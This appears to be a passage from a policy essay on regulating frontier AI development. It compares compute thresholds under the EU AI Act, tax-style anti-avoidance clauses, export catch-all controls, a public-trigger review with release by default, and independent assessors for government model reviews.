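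The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) marks on the Act's text. The proposal did not change the 10^25 presumption. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the final version is now law. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the new law sets limits on the power of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These limits concern AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Companies may therefore dispute which authority is in charge of a product even when the underlying model is clearly above the threshold.

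The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. After four months, it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will designate models below the threshold, or how often it will accept a rebuttal.

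### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have dealt with creative compliance for much longer than AI regulators have. Many countries back their precise tax rules with an anti-avoidance clause, which lets the authority disregard arrangements made to escape a rule. Since 2010 the US tax code has required many transactions to have "economic substance". These transactions must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from their effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving that tax.

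David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that anti-avoidance clauses can make the law simpler. Suppose a short tax rule gives the wrong result for an odd transaction that five companies carry out each year. The government could ignore a mistake that small. But once advisers notice it, five thousand companies will carry out the same transaction to save tax, and the legislature will have to add another rule, which will have mistakes of its own. An anti-avoidance clause stops companies from exploiting the mistake, so the legislature can keep the short rule and tolerate the rare error. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) likewise suggests that schemes to get round simple commands may make some complexity unavoidable.

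A compute law could contain a similar clause. It might let the Attorney General add together the operations of several companies, or count those used to train a teacher model, if a main purpose of the arrangement was to stay below the threshold. Its effect would vary with the method of avoidance:

- Two companies that split one training run between them would probably lose their exemption if emails showed that they had planned it to avoid the law.
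- A developer that simply used less data would probably keep its exemption. Someone who smokes less because tobacco tax went up has not avoided the tax in the objectionable sense, and this developer has likewise done less of what the law covers.
- Anthropic would also have kept its exemption for most of its 2026 models, since it appears to have used fewer than 10^26 operations because its algorithms were efficient.

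An anti-avoidance clause is therefore narrower than the Commission's power to designate, because it catches artificial arrangements but does not help when a proxy no longer tracks the risk. The remaining discretion is mostly about purpose. A laboratory nearly always has some commercial reason to distil a model or buy one from a partner, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

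General anti-avoidance clauses can seem unfair because a company can obey every specific rule and still lose its case. Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach*, examine this objection by comparing several countries. Britain tries to address it by requiring its tax authority to show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, and to ask an independent panel for its opinion first. Ordinary taxpayers never come near that test, so most of the uncertainty falls on people who deliberately test the limits of the law. An AI statute could easily include both protections, though the panel would need members who understand how developers train models.

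### Lists, catch-all controls and a holding category

American export law combines precision and discretion by looking at the buyer as well as the product. The Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled items, many with exact technical limits. A pump below the limits can go to most countries without a licence. But catch-all controls apply to unlisted items if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for certain purposes, such as making chemical weapons. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of such use, so it cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The department also publishes warning signs, such as a customer who declines the usual installation and training.

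This closes the loophole that lets a manufacturer redesign a product to fall just outside the list and then sell it to a weapons programme. It is less effective for products that many kinds of buyers could use dangerously. Most Chinese buyers of Nvidia's A800 were technology companies with ordinary commercial uses for it, so controls on military users did little to stop those sales.

Under a catch-all export rule, exporters have to judge their customers' intentions, and officials can decide that a particular buyer or use is too risky. The is-informed letter to Anthropic relied partly on such a rule, stretched to cover every foreigner. A catch-all limits officials only if the uses and countries it names stay narrow.

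Since 2012 the department has also had a holding category, 0Y521, for items that deserve control but are not yet on the list. To use it, Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and must find either that the item would give a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies the control. It then publishes a description of the item. The control begins quickly and normally expires after a year unless the government extends it. In the meantime, officials can write a permanent entry and ask allied countries to adopt the same one.

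Commerce has already used the category for AI. In January 2020 it placed controls on exports to every country except Canada of a type of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The published description was narrow and technical, so a company could tell from it whether its product was covered. All companies selling such software faced the same requirement.

The holding category lets officials control a new danger before the list is next revised. Officials still choose what to control and whether to grant each licence, but other departments must agree, competitors get equal treatment, and someone has to renew the decision. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. An 0Y521 entry for Fable might have described models that could break into a defended network without human help, in which case it might also have covered GPT-5.5.

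Developers could still design around the published description, although a capability is harder to reduce than a data rate. Unless Congress changed the law, the category would control model weights much better than access to a model, because using a model on an American server may not count as an export.

### A public trigger with a secret test

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review some models before release and that parts of the process should stay secret. Export officials have long published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could treat AI models similarly. Developers would know from a published trigger that a review was coming, and classified tests would then measure how dangerous the model was.

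De Mooy poses five questions that any framework should answer. The table compares the order with De Mooy's answers and shows what officials would still decide.

| Question | Under Executive Order 14409 | De Mooy's answer | What officials would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold | A public trigger, followed by classified tests | How to run and score the tests |
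| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days of access, with nothing said about what follows | A fixed maximum, then release by default | Whether to invoke another law before time runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Partners whom officials and the developer choose together | Partners who meet published criteria | Whether an applicant meets them |
| What if a decision is wrong? | The order gives no right to reasons or an appeal | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | What to redact for national security |
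| What does the public learn? | Nothing that the order requires | Yearly figures, and prompt notice of any restriction | Which technical findings to classify |

A public trigger would let developers plan ahead. It could be a number of computing operations or a kind of capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help. A number alone would have the same loopholes as every other compute threshold, so De Mooy would use it only as a screen. Officials would also check whether later training had changed what a model could do and consider how widely the developer planned to release it. They would have authority to update the criteria, which returns some discretion to them, but they would have to publish the new criteria.

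Under release by default, a developer could release its model if officials reached no decision in time. This would address Neil Chilson's complaint that officials can delay a model by not deciding. A review would have to end in one of five stated ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

American merger law has worked roughly this way since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies can complete the deal. Officials who need longer must formally demand more information, and to block the merger they must go to court. They still have some informal influence. Companies hoping to avoid the formal demand sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, which gives officials another month. A developer that wanted good relations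 with the National Security Agency might well do the same.

The default would matter most if officials found something alarming on day 29. De Mooy would let them restrict the model if they cited a legal power and gave their reasons, but the order creates no such power and export law may not provide one. De Mooy acknowledges that the order does not let the government force companies to hand over models. The government would instead rely on companies wanting to announce that they had passed. Congress would have to grant a stronger power, and without it a deadline might let a dangerous model through.

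De Mooy also proposes consequences for officials who fail to report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, publish a log of any extensions, and, if they kept failing, lose the programme unless legislators renewed it. These measures would make it harder for officials to secretly apply the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" more strictly to one company than to another, though they would not settle what it means.

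No version of the review would deal well with the dangers of several models working together. Each model might pass review alone, but together they could have tools and permissions that none of them had individually. De Mooy would eventually extend reviews to whole systems and hold whoever assembles them accountable. A precise trigger for system reviews would be hard to write, since a business can connect a new tool in an afternoon.

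### Separating the people who set the test from those who apply it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on who exercises the discretion. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decide which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Iris Liu, the paper's author, proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department.

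The assessors would examine the evidence, and government agencies would make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services after an outside check of their security. The extra step would take time and money, but it would make it harder for an official to designate a model on a hunch, or to clear one without proper scrutiny, because someone else would have recorded the test results.

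These centres do not depend on developers for money, so they have no financial interest in whether a particular model qualifies. They are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. A centre assessing a Claude model during the department's dispute with Anthropic would have known its main customer's opinion of the company. Letting a civilian agency choose the assessors would reduce this problem.

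Liu's second recommendation is to choose the trusted partners using criteria based on what an organisation does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that writes technical standards, would publish these criteria after consulting the security agencies. One criterion might admit any company that maintains software for hospitals or power grids and can fix a serious flaw within a week. A small firm could then see why it had failed to qualify, and the developer's existing customers would no longer have an automatic advantage. Officials would still have to decide what counts as a serious flaw, and whom to admit first if more organisations qualified than the developer could safely supply.
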